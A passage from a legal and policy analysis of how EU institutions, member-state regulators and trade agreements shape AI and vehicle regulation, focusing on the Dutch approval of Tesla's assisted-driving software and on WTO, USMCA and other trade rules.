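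The Office is not independent of politics either. The Act treats it as part of the Commission, which also promotes AI investment and negotiates trade with the United States, home to most of the companies concerned. Uuk, again citing the *New York Times*, notes that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to tighten regulation because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's own party, said enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted. If the Office hesitates, all 27 countries are affected at once, whereas Article 79 leaves other authorities free to act when a national authority hesitates.

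The Commission opened its first formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, into the online platform X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. That was faster than most of Ireland's large data protection cases, but two years is a long time for an AI product that may change every few months.

Central supervision is probably the better choice for products from the largest AI developers, because expertise is scarce and the home state has a conflict of interest. The weaker part of the design is that B must wait while the Office decides. The GDPR's three-month urgency measure shows that a host state can have a temporary power alongside a central or lead authority. A similar power in Article 75 would let B suspend a dangerous system on its own market while the Office investigated, without letting B decide the case for the rest of the EU.

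## How one country's approval of Tesla's driving software spread

The AI Act leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle law, which gives the approving country far more influence over the rest of the EU. Once one national authority approves a new model, the other member states normally have to admit it. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved software that steers, brakes and accelerates a Tesla on ordinary roads while the driver watches with hands off the wheel. Some of the software's functions conflict with existing rules, so the approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands. By early December about a dozen EU countries allowed the system, and a vote on admitting it across the EU was possible on 15 December.

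### How type-approval works

Type-approval is the procedure in which a public authority certifies that a type of vehicle, or a part such as a braking system, meets the EU's technical requirements. The current rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). A manufacturer can apply to the authority of whichever member state it chooses. If the authority approves the design, the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each car of that design, and the other states must register those cars without testing them again. RDW, the Dutch authority, alone issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components.

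This recognition is stronger than any Malta obtained for its gambling licences, because all the authorities apply the same requirements. Choosing an authority is like choosing a notified body for other products, except that a public authority always signs the certificate. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them afterwards, which complicates any deal for the EU and the United States to accept each other's car standards.

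An authority can still apply common requirements badly. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during tests. European authorities had approved those cars. The 2018 regulation therefore made other states check cars already on sale and let them restrict dangerous ones. It also let the Commission test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

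### Article 39, step by step

Ordinary type-approval doesn't work for a technology that the rules did not foresee. Article 39 of the regulation provides an exemption:

1. The manufacturer explains to one national authority why its technology is incompatible with the rules. It must present test results showing that the technology is at least as safe, and protects the environment at least as well, as the rules require.
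2. The authority may grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. It must then send the supporting file to the Commission and the other member states.
3. Any other state's authority may accept the provisional approval for its own territory by informing the first authority in writing. It doesn't have to accept.
4. The Commission drafts a decision for the whole EU, and a committee of national representatives, the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, votes on it. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
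5. If the Commission authorises the technology, the approval becomes valid in every member state. The Commission can attach restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles.
6. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later, and the other countries' acceptances lose their basis.

After a vote that misses the threshold, the Commission can amend its draft and hold another vote. The six months start only when it formally adopts a decision to refuse, and the national approvals stay in force until then.

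Even a refusal might not remove the technology from the road. Cars built under the provisional approval before it expires can still be sold and registered in the countries that accepted it. That exception suits factory-installed equipment, but Tesla can also add its system to existing cars with a software update. The article does not make clear whether the company would have to switch the system off in those cars after a refusal.

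After a favourable vote, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the ordinary rules to the new technology immediately. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, expects this to take around two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology.

### Why the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly

The AI Act lists the vehicle regulation in a separate part of Annex I, for products that already had their own system of approval before sale. The Act's requirements on data, logging and human oversight therefore don't bind carmakers, even though software that controls a car's steering and brakes is an obvious candidate for the high-risk category. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

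That duty probably does not cover an exemption under Article 39, because the exemption is a decision about one manufacturer's technology. The authorities judging Tesla's system must decide whether it is at least as safe as the existing vehicle rules require, but they don't have to consider whether it would meet the AI Act's standard for training data. Traficom did raise a related concern that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it wasn't trained for.

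### What RDW approved

Tesla sold the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. It is not legally self-driving, because the driver remains responsible for the car and must be ready to take over at any moment. A camera checks that the driver's eyes are on the road.

Hands-free driving was already legal on motorways. According to RDW, BMW has an approval for it, and Ford obtained one through Article 39. Tesla's system also works in towns and on country roads, and starts manoeuvres by itself, such as overtaking. According to Traficom, it departs from the rules in two other ways. It can follow the speed of surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the limit, and it operates as a single neural system, while the rules are written for separate functions that an authority can test one by one.

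RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Tesla and RDW give different measures of the testing in that period. Tesla's figures, reported in The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026), include 1.6 million kilometres of driving on EU roads, 4,500 tests on closed tracks and 13,000 ride-along evaluations. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe.

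### The countries that followed

Lithuania was the first to accept the Dutch approval, within seven weeks. The table shows when countries accepted it or, where only a later report is available, the date by which they had.

| Country | Accepted the Dutch approval |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | By 29 May 2026 |
| Estonia | By 29 May 2026 |
| Belgium | 10 June 2026 |
| Denmark | 10 June 2026 |
| Slovenia | By 12 September 2026 |
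| Czech Republic | By 8 October 2026 |
| Italy | By 25 November 2026 |

The first dates come from *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026), published by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads and has been the system's most persistent critic. The Greek government announced a bill in May to authorise the system.

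The latest counts differ slightly. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters report of 4 December, refers to the Netherlands and "nearly a dozen other countries". Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, counts twelve that have recognised the Dutch approval. Most are small. In September there were six countries, including the Netherlands, with about 42 million people in total, less than a tenth of the EU's population. Italy's decision more than doubled that total.

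### The postponed vote

The committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting. Traficom had expected a vote in October, but disagreement over speeding helped delay it until December at the earliest. The December meeting then moved from the 1st to the 7th and finally to the 15th (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). Nobody gave a reason for the changes. The draft agenda for the 15th is the first to mention a possible vote.

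Tesla changed the software during the delay. The version that RDW approved let drivers set the car to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, which would allow 120 km/h on a road with a limit of 80. Tesla argued that the car would otherwise obstruct traffic, or drive very slowly whenever it misread a sign. Other governments objected, and the maximum is now 10%, or 88 km/h on the same road. Jakobi reports that the setting also returns to zero each time the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and that the car warns inattentive drivers earlier.

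Germany had not accepted the Dutch approval, but its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, backed quick EU-wide approval on 6 October. Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, reports that Bilger's ministry had agreed the 10% limit with Tesla in September and considered the old name misleading. France first said it would oppose the system, then decided to run its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister announced that France would vote in favour, and his ministry asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads.

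France and Germany have about a third of the EU's population. If both had opposed the system, they could have blocked it with two more countries, such as Sweden and Finland. With both in favour, approval looks likely but not certain. Even if every country that has accepted the Dutch approval votes in favour, adding France and Germany would bring the total to only 14 or 15 states. The seven countries in the table, together with the Netherlands, France and Germany, have about 59% of the population, so adding Spain or Poland could bring the total to the required share.

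The text may also change again before the vote. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of modifications on 10 November, and Jakobi describes a Commission letter saying that all parties still consider technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns.

### How good the safety evidence is

RDW compared data from test cars that drove in Europe using the system with data from recent Teslas that didn't have it. Its specialists checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the company's statistics, and RDW also ran its own tests. It first concluded that the system was "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it said only that the system is "at least as safe". Article 39 requires only equivalent safety, so the weaker claim would be enough.

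By mid-June nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW, which doesn't define a relevant incident. This record is reassuring about frequent, obvious failures, but it is almost no evidence about deaths. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion kilometres driven, so ordinary drivers would be expected to cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance.

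Tesla has made much bolder claims, and its evidence for them is poor. Reuters asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine a study that Tesla had sent to European regulators (*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech*, Claims Journal, 2026). In the study, Tesla compared its own trained drivers, using the system, with ordinary owners driving manually. The study covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted events such as hard braking, sharp cornering and honking instead. Hard braking has some connection with crashes, but honking is a poor guide to danger. All seven said the study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

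Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026) explains a different problem with Tesla's American statistics. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag opened, but the national rate it used for comparison included milder crashes. The average car in the national rate was also more than 12 years old, and new cars are safer with or without self-driving software.

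After Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given such figures to RDW, the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval, according to Gore-Langton's *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026). RDW denied being misled, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW based its decision on European data and its own tests, so the flaws in the American figures don't show that the decision was wrong, but they do show why it matters that outsiders can check those tests.

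### ETSC's objections and the closed safety file

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions, and it later wrote to the Commission and national ministers. Its most basic objection is that no public evidence shows a safety benefit. It cites American research that found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes beyond what automatic emergency braking and similar equipment already achieve. EU law already requires such equipment in new cars. RDW replies that the system helps a driver who uses it correctly, and that strict monitoring keeps the driver attentive.

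ETSC doubts that drivers will stay attentive. American investigators concluded in March 2026 that drivers' overreliance on assistance systems contributed to two fatal crashes, and a test track can't show how people behave after months of uneventful driving. RDW has responded in part by requiring Tesla to report on the system monthly instead of annually, which should reveal problems earlier, but only after the system is in use.

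American authorities are also investigating whether FSD runs red lights and fails to warn drivers when glare or dirt impairs its cameras. RDW says that the European software is different and that the two versions are not directly comparable. This is a fair reason not to apply American crash figures to Europe, but a weaker one for disregarding the investigations, since both versions rely on cameras and on a human who is supposed to notice mistakes.

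In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC asked governments to reject two of the system's speed functions. Reducing the margin over the speed limit to 10% addressed much of this criticism. But even if the car applies the margin correctly, it can go too fast if it has misread the limit, and a Belgian safety organisation found in September that it often misread limits.

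ETSC also asked who would investigate a serious crash in a country that had accepted the Dutch approval. According to ETSC (2026), RDW told a meeting on 1 July that it would contact that country's authorities to discuss the situation. That leaves open who would lead the investigation and whether the public would see the result. ETSC wants independent investigations like those for aircraft accidents, because a software fault in one car is present in thousands of others.

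RDW has not published the evidence behind its decision. In emails from April 2025, Tesla asked for an assurance that RDW would "never" release a document about the system. RDW says it withholds the information on its own initiative, because manufacturers share trade secrets during type-approval. Carscoops reports that regulators in six other European countries, including Germany and Denmark, also refuse to release what they hold.

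Article 39 entitles other governments to the file with the test results, so they can question RDW's reasoning before they accept its approval or vote. Researchers and road users can't do this, and the committee meets in private. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) argues that Articles 39 and 40 together turn a decision about one product into a major policy decision, with no formal opportunity for outsiders to comment. That objection holds even if the system is safe. RDW could protect source code and still publish its test methods, its results and its definition of a relevant incident.

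### A lenient authority or a capable one

Tesla chose the Netherlands deliberately, and in November 2025 it called the Dutch regulator, RDW, its "main path" into Europe (MarkLines, *Tesla says European approval for FSD coming in February, regulator says no*). *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla staff wrote that the company's leadership would judge RDW's "goodwill" by whether testing started on time. They also disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months' work and argued that Tesla's own test reports should be enough. RDW offered to watch some tests remotely, and one of its employees invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort.

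Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation told Reuters that the exchanges made them doubt RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of any assessment and does not make it less thorough. The emails support the experts' concern about the relationship, but they don't show that RDW passed a system that should have failed. RDW also resisted some of the pressure. It denied Tesla's claim that it had promised approval in February 2026, and it didn't approve the system until April.

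The Dutch regulator, RDW, spent 18 months and thousands of hours on the file, so Tesla was probably not looking for the weakest regulator. RDW is experienced, and some authority has to assess a new technology first. But it accepted things that other governments would not, above all the 50% speed margin. RDW is best described as a capable regulator that was more willing than several others to approve a new kind of system. It is hard to judge whether it was too willing while its evidence remains secret.

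The Dutch decision gave Tesla a starting point it could not have got from France or Sweden. Reuters found that other countries' regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide how to vote. Each acceptance also makes refusal harder, because a refusal would now take a paid feature away from customers in about a dozen countries. Even so, the states that held out changed the product, and the lower speed margin should also reach drivers in the countries that had accepted the higher one.

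### Choosing to accept and having to accept

So far, no country has had to allow the system because the Netherlands did. Under the three-part test, Dutch approval opens a host state's market only if that state agrees. Lithuania and Denmark chose to accept the Dutch standard, and their voters can hold their own governments responsible for it.

It is unclear how carefully those governments examined the software. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, writes that the first five countries to follow tested nothing themselves. That is too sweeping for Belgium, because Flanders had authorised a testing programme, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026). In Denmark, the motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour, yet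 the road authority accepted the approval. A small country can reasonably rely on RDW if the alternative is to repeat 18 months of work for a few thousand cars, but a mistake by RDW can then spread to every country that relies on it.

Finland also has few compatible cars, about 6,500, but Traficom used that as a reason not to hurry. In June it was broadly positive about the system and did not dispute its potential to reduce accidents. It was less sure that drivers with their hands off the wheel could recover control on an icy road, where the wheel may be turning as they reach for it. It also questioned how the car would overtake on winding two-way roads with poor visibility. A Dutch authority is less likely to encounter those conditions, so Finland had good reason to make its own assessment. But while it waited, Finnish drivers went without any safety benefit the system provides.

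A favourable vote would end that choice. Finland and Sweden would have to admit the system even if either country voted against it, which would meet the first and second parts of the test. An authority could still restrict the cars if it found a serious risk, but it would have to justify this to the Commission and the other states. National traffic law would still govern how people drive. In 2009 the CJEU let Italy ban motorcycles from towing trailers for safety reasons, even though the ban kept a lawful product off the market. But no common EU rules covered that matter, so a ban on hands-free driving aimed at an EU-approved system would be much harder to defend.

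The obligation would come from a decision by at least 15 governments and the Commission, and would cover a stricter version of the software than the one first approved by RDW, the Dutch authority. RDW would still have a large role afterwards, because it issued the approval and receives Tesla's monthly reports. If the system performs badly in a Finnish winter, Finland will depend partly on RDW to notice the problem and make Tesla fix it.

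## What trade agreements require

Finland may have to admit Tesla's system even if it votes against the system, because EU members have agreed to follow majority decisions and have a court to enforce them. Countries that only trade with one another have rarely made such commitments. Most trade agreements let the importing country write its own rules but limit how it treats foreign suppliers under them.

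These agreements would matter to state B if the company behind the companion chatbot were in the United States or Singapore instead of state A. They could also bring another country's rules into the whole EU, since the EU negotiates trade agreements for all its members.

### The WTO's agreement on services

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has applied to all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995. It classifies services by how they reach the customer. When a chatbot running in California serves a subscriber in B, that is cross-border supply, because the service crosses the border but neither the company nor the customer does. A country can allow cross-border supply while restricting other kinds, such as services that foreign companies provide through local branches.

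The duty not to favour one WTO member over another applies to almost every service. But the two duties that do most to open markets, market access and national treatment, apply only where a country has promised them in its schedule, which lists its promises service by service. The US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* describes these promises as results of negotiation rather than general obligations.

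Article XVI, on market access, prohibits six kinds of limit. Most are quotas, for example on the number of suppliers or the value of their sales, and the others concern a supplier's legal form and foreign ownership. They do not include a rule that a chatbot may not plead with users to keep talking. EU law is very different, because it requires B to justify almost any rule that makes a foreign service harder to sell.

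The national treatment rule in Article XVII requires B to treat foreign services no less favourably than similar domestic ones. B's rule would comply if it applied equally to local chatbots and did not give them a competitive advantage. The article does not require B to ask whether the company already follows another country's rules.

Article VI covers domestic regulation. Where B has made a commitment, it must apply its general rules reasonably, objectively and impartially. The article also called for negotiations to keep licensing requirements and technical standards from becoming unnecessary barriers. About 70 members agreed on rules in 2021, but these mostly concern procedure, such as publishing the requirements and handling licence applications within a reasonable time.

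Recognition of foreign licences and certificates is voluntary. Under Article VII, a country "may" recognise requirements that a supplier has met elsewhere, either by agreement or on its own initiative. If it does so for one country, it must give others an adequate opportunity to show that their requirements deserve the same treatment. For instance, if the EU accepted American audits of AI services, Japan could ask for a chance to prove that its audits were as good.

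If B broke a commitment, it could still rely on the general exceptions in Article XIV, which cover public morals, public order, health, privacy and the prevention of fraud. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* prohibits a country from applying such a measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries with similar conditions, or to a disguised restriction on trade.

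Commitments from the 1990s can cover products that did not exist then. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, held that China's promise on distributing sound recordings covered music sold over the internet, because the terms were general enough for their meaning to change over time. The EU and the United States both opened much of their computer services markets to foreign suppliers. A virtual friend is arguably either a computer service or a form of entertainment, and a WTO panel would have to decide which before it could determine what B had promised.

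### Antigua's case against the American gambling ban

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, had licensed companies that took bets from Americans over the internet. US federal law made this a crime. Antigua complained to the WTO in 2003. The dispute resembles the one between Malta and Germany, except that Antigua and the United States do not share a single market.

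The US schedule promised full market access for "other recreational services (except sporting)". The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) argued on appeal that no American commitment covered gambling, because it was a sporting service and therefore excluded. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the classification that countries had used to negotiate their schedules listed gambling as a recreational service separate from sport. The ruling meant that the United States had committed to opening its market to online betting, apparently without intending to.

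The Appellate Body next held that a ban counts as a quota. It treated three federal statutes that prohibited remote betting altogether as a quota of zero, which broke the market access commitment. The campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale warned that the same reasoning would apply to any ban in a fully committed sector, even one on dumping toxic waste. The warning is correct about the commitment, but a government can still defend such a ban under the exceptions.

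The United States defended the ban as protecting public morals and public order, citing organised crime, money laundering, fraud, and gambling by children and addicts. The panel that first heard the case accepted these aims but found the ban unnecessary because the United States had not consulted Antigua about milder measures beforehand. Cleary Gottlieb explains that the Appellate Body reversed this finding in 2005 and held that the laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order. Talks with Antigua might have failed, so the United States could not be expected to use them as an alternative.

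The defence nevertheless failed in part. Another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. The WTO Appellate Body's report, *United States* (2005), found that the United States had not shown that its bans on such bets applied to domestic as well as foreign suppliers, so the defence failed the condition about discrimination. The unequal treatment was similar to that in *Gambelli*, where Italy fought gambling abroad while promoting it at home.

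No one required the United States to accept Antiguan licences. It could have complied by stopping American companies from taking remote bets on horses. Instead it left the law on horse racing in place, and a second panel found in March 2007 that it had not complied. That May it announced that it would withdraw its gambling commitment, which GATS allows if a country offers other members compensation. It agreed to open other services to the EU, Canada and Japan, but did not settle with Antigua.

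Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. The arbitrators allowed $21 million, because they assumed the United States would have complied by opening only horse-race betting. Blocking American imports would have hurt Antigua more than the United States, so Antigua was allowed to suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. In 2013 it announced plans for a website that would sell American films and music without paying the owners, but the site never opened.

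The case would worry a small country more than a large one. If B banned companion chatbots entirely after promising to open that market, the American government could challenge the ban as a quota of zero. The company could not sue, because only governments can bring WTO cases. A losing government can delay the outcome indefinitely by appealing, because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

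### Accepting a foreign certificate

Trade officials use "mutual recognition" for two arrangements. In the first, a country accepts a foreign laboratory's certificate that an imported product meets domestic rules. In the second, it accepts a product that meets only the exporting country's rules. Only the second can let a lenient foreign legislature decide what people in the importing country can buy.

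The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages countries to use common standards and to accept each other's rules, but it doesn't compel them to do either. It covers goods, such as a talking doll, but not services, such as a chatbot subscription. A country's technical rules may not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, and they should generally build on international standards. The importing country must give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent, but only if it is satisfied that they achieve its own aims. It must also accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided it trusts them as much as its own.

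To establish trust in each other's product testing, the EU and countries including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have concluded agreements on conformity assessment. These let manufacturers have their products tested at home instead of abroad. The agreement with the United States dates from 1998 and lists several sectors, but its parts on medical devices and electrical safety never worked as planned because American regulators were unwilling to rely on European testing bodies.

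Its part on telecommunications equipment has recently become more useful. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU confirmed that American bodies can act as notified bodies for every essential requirement of its radio equipment directive, including cybersecurity. The two sides also promised to negotiate a separate recognition agreement on cybersecurity. The GMF, a transatlantic think tank, expects that agreement to include aligned standards.

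A doll that connects to the internet counts as radio equipment. If it needed an outside cybersecurity certificate, its American maker could get one from an American body, and the doll could then go on sale in all 27 EU member states. But the certificate would have to confirm that the doll met EU rules, whether or not American law required anything similar.

Article 39 of the AI Act follows the same model. A certifier in a non-EU country may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the certifier meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Under the preamble, the Commission should pursue such agreements. An agreement would make little difference to the developer of the applicant-ranking tool, who needs no certifier, but would matter more to a foreign company selling biometric identification systems or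 medical software.

The risk is again a lax certifier, but one outside the EU is harder to deal with. If a careless body in Toronto approved a faulty system, it could enter B's market through any member state, and B would have to find the fault afterwards. The EU can at least end the arrangement. In May 2021 it stopped recognising Swiss certificates for medical devices after talks on a wider treaty with Switzerland collapsed. The quality of the certificates had not changed, which suggests that recognition depends on political relations as well as technical competence.

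### Accepting the other country's rules

Australia and New Zealand have gone much further. Under the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement, in force since May 1998, a product that is legal to sell in one country can be sold in the other, even if it does not meet the standards there. The WTO agreement lets the importing country compare the two sets of rules first, but this arrangement does not. It also covers goods imported from elsewhere, so a Chinese manufacturer whose product is legal to sell in one of the two countries can sell it in both.

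If Australia banned dolls that encourage children to keep secrets from their parents and New Zealand did not, a Chinese company that could lawfully sell such a doll in Auckland could also sell it in Sydney. Australia's ban would mainly restrict companies that had not qualified to sell these dolls in New Zealand.

The two governments limited this risk with exemptions. These have included:

- firearms, fireworks and indecent material
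- gaming machines
- medicines and medical devices
- road vehicles
- hazardous substances and industrial chemicals

Customs, tax and intellectual property law also stay outside the arrangement. Either country can suspend recognition of a product for up to twelve months to protect health, safety or the environment. Ministers can use that time to decide whether both countries need a common standard. Australia could therefore keep the doll out of its shops at first, but to keep it out for longer it would need New Zealand to agree to a common rule or a lasting exemption.

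The exemptions would remove several important AI products from the arrangement. Software that diagnoses disease could count as a medical device, and an assisted-driving system is part of a car. A companion chatbot subscription would probably fall outside even without an exemption, because the arrangement covers only goods and people's qualifications for regulated occupations. A separate protocol governs trade in services between the two countries and relies on market access and equal treatment instead.

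So even the most generous arrangement of this kind excludes many products whose failure could kill someone, along with gambling machines, on which moral views differ. Its two member countries also have similar legal systems, living standards and expectations of their regulators. The arrangement shows that governments can accept each other's product rules, but it is a poor guide to what the EU and the United States would accept for AI.

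### Source code and data flows

Newer trade agreements can limit AI regulation without requiring governments to recognise foreign rules. Many have a digital chapter that stops governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale, or from requiring companies to keep data in the country. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* lists both among the subjects covered by the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that the UK has also joined. Software companies wanted the source code rule because they feared officials would pass their code to local competitors.

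A regulator may also want the code for a legitimate reason, such as finding out why a hiring tool rejects older women. Whether the regulator can get the code depends on the trade agreement's exceptions. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, and the EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, have different exceptions.

| | USMCA | EU–New Zealand |
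|---|---|---|
| What a government may not demand as a condition of sale | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it | Source code |
| Who may still obtain it | Regulators and courts | Regulators, police, courts and conformity assessment bodies |
| When | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Before or after sale, to check compliance with the law, including on discrimination and bias |
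| Data rules it prohibits | Bans and restrictions on business data transfers across borders | Listed measures that force companies to store or process data locally |
| Exception for data rules | Measures necessary for a legitimate public policy aim, if they are not arbitrary, discriminatory or stricter than needed | General exceptions like those in GATS, plus whatever privacy protection each side considers appropriate |

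Both agreements require the authority to protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. Both would also let an authority demand the ranking tool's code after receiving complaints about it. They differ when a government wants to examine every such tool before it goes on sale. The EU–New Zealand text expressly allows access at that stage, but under USMCA the developer could argue that routine submission of code is not a "specific" investigation or inspection.

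B wanted an outside audit. The private auditor would qualify for the EU–New Zealand exception if it acted as a conformity assessment body. Qualifying would be harder under USMCA, which names only regulators and courts. But an auditor can learn a good deal without the code by submitting thousands of invented CVs and comparing the scores. The behaviour of modern AI systems also depends mostly on weights, which are numerical values learned in training. The agreements refer to source code and algorithms, and it is unclear whether weights count as either.

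The AI Act lets an authority demand source code only after other checks on a system have proved insufficient, so this power should be compatible with both texts. The GDPR's limits on sending personal data abroad are also allowed under the EU–New Zealand agreement, because neither side has to show that its privacy rules are necessary. Under the USMCA wording, a government would have to show that similar limits are no stricter than needed.

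The American government came to think that these clauses could hinder regulation. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for proposals on data flows and source code in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. No tribunal has ruled on whether the clauses would defeat an AI law, but lawmakers may drop a proposal because someone warns them that it could breach a treaty.

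### ASEAN's digital economy agreement

The eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed a Digital Economy Framework Agreement on 14 November 2026. It is legally binding and will enter into force in May 2027, 180 days after signing, according to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026). In a June statement on the end of the negotiations, ASEAN (2026) included AI among the "emerging technologies" that the agreement covers.

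ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) shows no sign of requiring members to admit AI products that another member has approved. The Japanese government's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), reported during the negotiations that the AI provisions set up cooperation and the sharing of good practice, without binding obligations. This could have changed before the signing, and the governments had not published the final text by 15 November, according to 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

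The agreement's intended design also makes a recognition duty unlikely. Cepeda quotes Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, as saying that ASEAN need not move at the pace of its slowest member. Countries that are ready can start a project, and others can join later. Singapore and Malaysia might then agree to trust each other's AI tests, but Vietnam would not have to accept the results.

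The indirect limits could matter more. Wired-Gov reported in June that the agreement would probably prohibit "unnecessary" data localisation and allow the rest. Whether a member could require a chatbot company to store children's conversations locally would then depend on what counts as unnecessary. On source code, Mahusin and Prilliadi wrote *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* in December 2025, about five months before the talks ended. They urged negotiators not to let the protection of algorithms stop governments from ensuring fairness and accountability, especially in high-risk uses.

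### The EU's promise on American car standards

In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States said they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars, which is close to the Trans-Tasman model. The statement is non-binding, as the International Business Times' *US Tariffs Deal Stokes 'Monster' Pick-up Fears In Europe* points out.

The two sets of standards differ in ways that affect safety. The EU requires new cars to have equipment such as automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. The road-safety group ETSC, in *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe's roads* (2025), accused the EU of putting convenience for trade ahead of saving lives. If the pledge took full effect, a car that met American rules could be sold throughout the EU without equipment that EU law requires.

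That has not happened. The EU has carried out its promises on tariffs. Parliament held its final vote on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *EU-US trade*, 2026), and the Council adopted the two regulations later that month (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026). But a Commission spokesperson quoted by WardsAuto in 2026 still described car standards as something the two sides had yet to agree on.

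Large American pick-up trucks have also been entering the EU through individual vehicle approval, which lets an authority approve a single vehicle that lacks ordinary type-approval. The procedure was meant for rare imports, but roughly 7,000 American pick-ups and SUVs were approved this way in 2024, according to Dealerfloor's *Safety rules endangering presence of US bakkies in Europe*. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated in *EU cave in on vehicle trade rules will cost European lives* that German bodies had approved 69% of the imported Ram pick-ups and Dutch bodies 30%. A Belgian dealer told the International Business Times that his trucks often came through Germany.

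This is better evidence of one member state's approvals affecting its neighbours than anything the joint statement has produced so far. It doesn't show that the German and Dutch authorities are the most lenient, since importers may prefer to work near large ports and dealers. The Commission has proposed tightening the procedure, and the changes are expected in 2027. American carmakers and the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, have objected (Vimal, 2026, *EU rules on pick-up trucks draw US automaker pushback*).

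The joint statement contains no similar promise about AI rules. It mentions AI only in the EU's plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The two sides did commit to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". That phrase is broad enough for the United States to raise the AI Act later, but the GMF names the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets as the subjects of continuing talks.

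The US government has pressed the EU on AI more directly. In April 2025 its mission in Brussels wrote to the European Commission to object to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The mission was asking the EU to change a European rule, which is different from asking it to admit any AI product that complies with American law.

A request that the EU accept US rules as equivalent to the AI Act would be hard to grant, because the United States has no general federal law on the safety of AI products. The EU would be treating the absence of a rule, or a patchwork of state laws, as equivalent to the Act. The European Parliament would have to consent to such an agreement. In the Council, however, a qualified majority can normally approve a trade agreement, so B could be bound to admit the American ranking tool after voting against the deal.

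## Whether companies and governments exploit lenient rules

Lenient rules spread only if companies move to find them or governments loosen their own to attract companies. A company that can serve 27 countries from one home state may choose that state for its tax rate, engineers or airport instead. Economists and lawyers have argued since the 1950s about whether companies and governments respond to lenient rules in these ways, mostly using evidence from local government, company law and car emissions.

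### Theories of competition between governments

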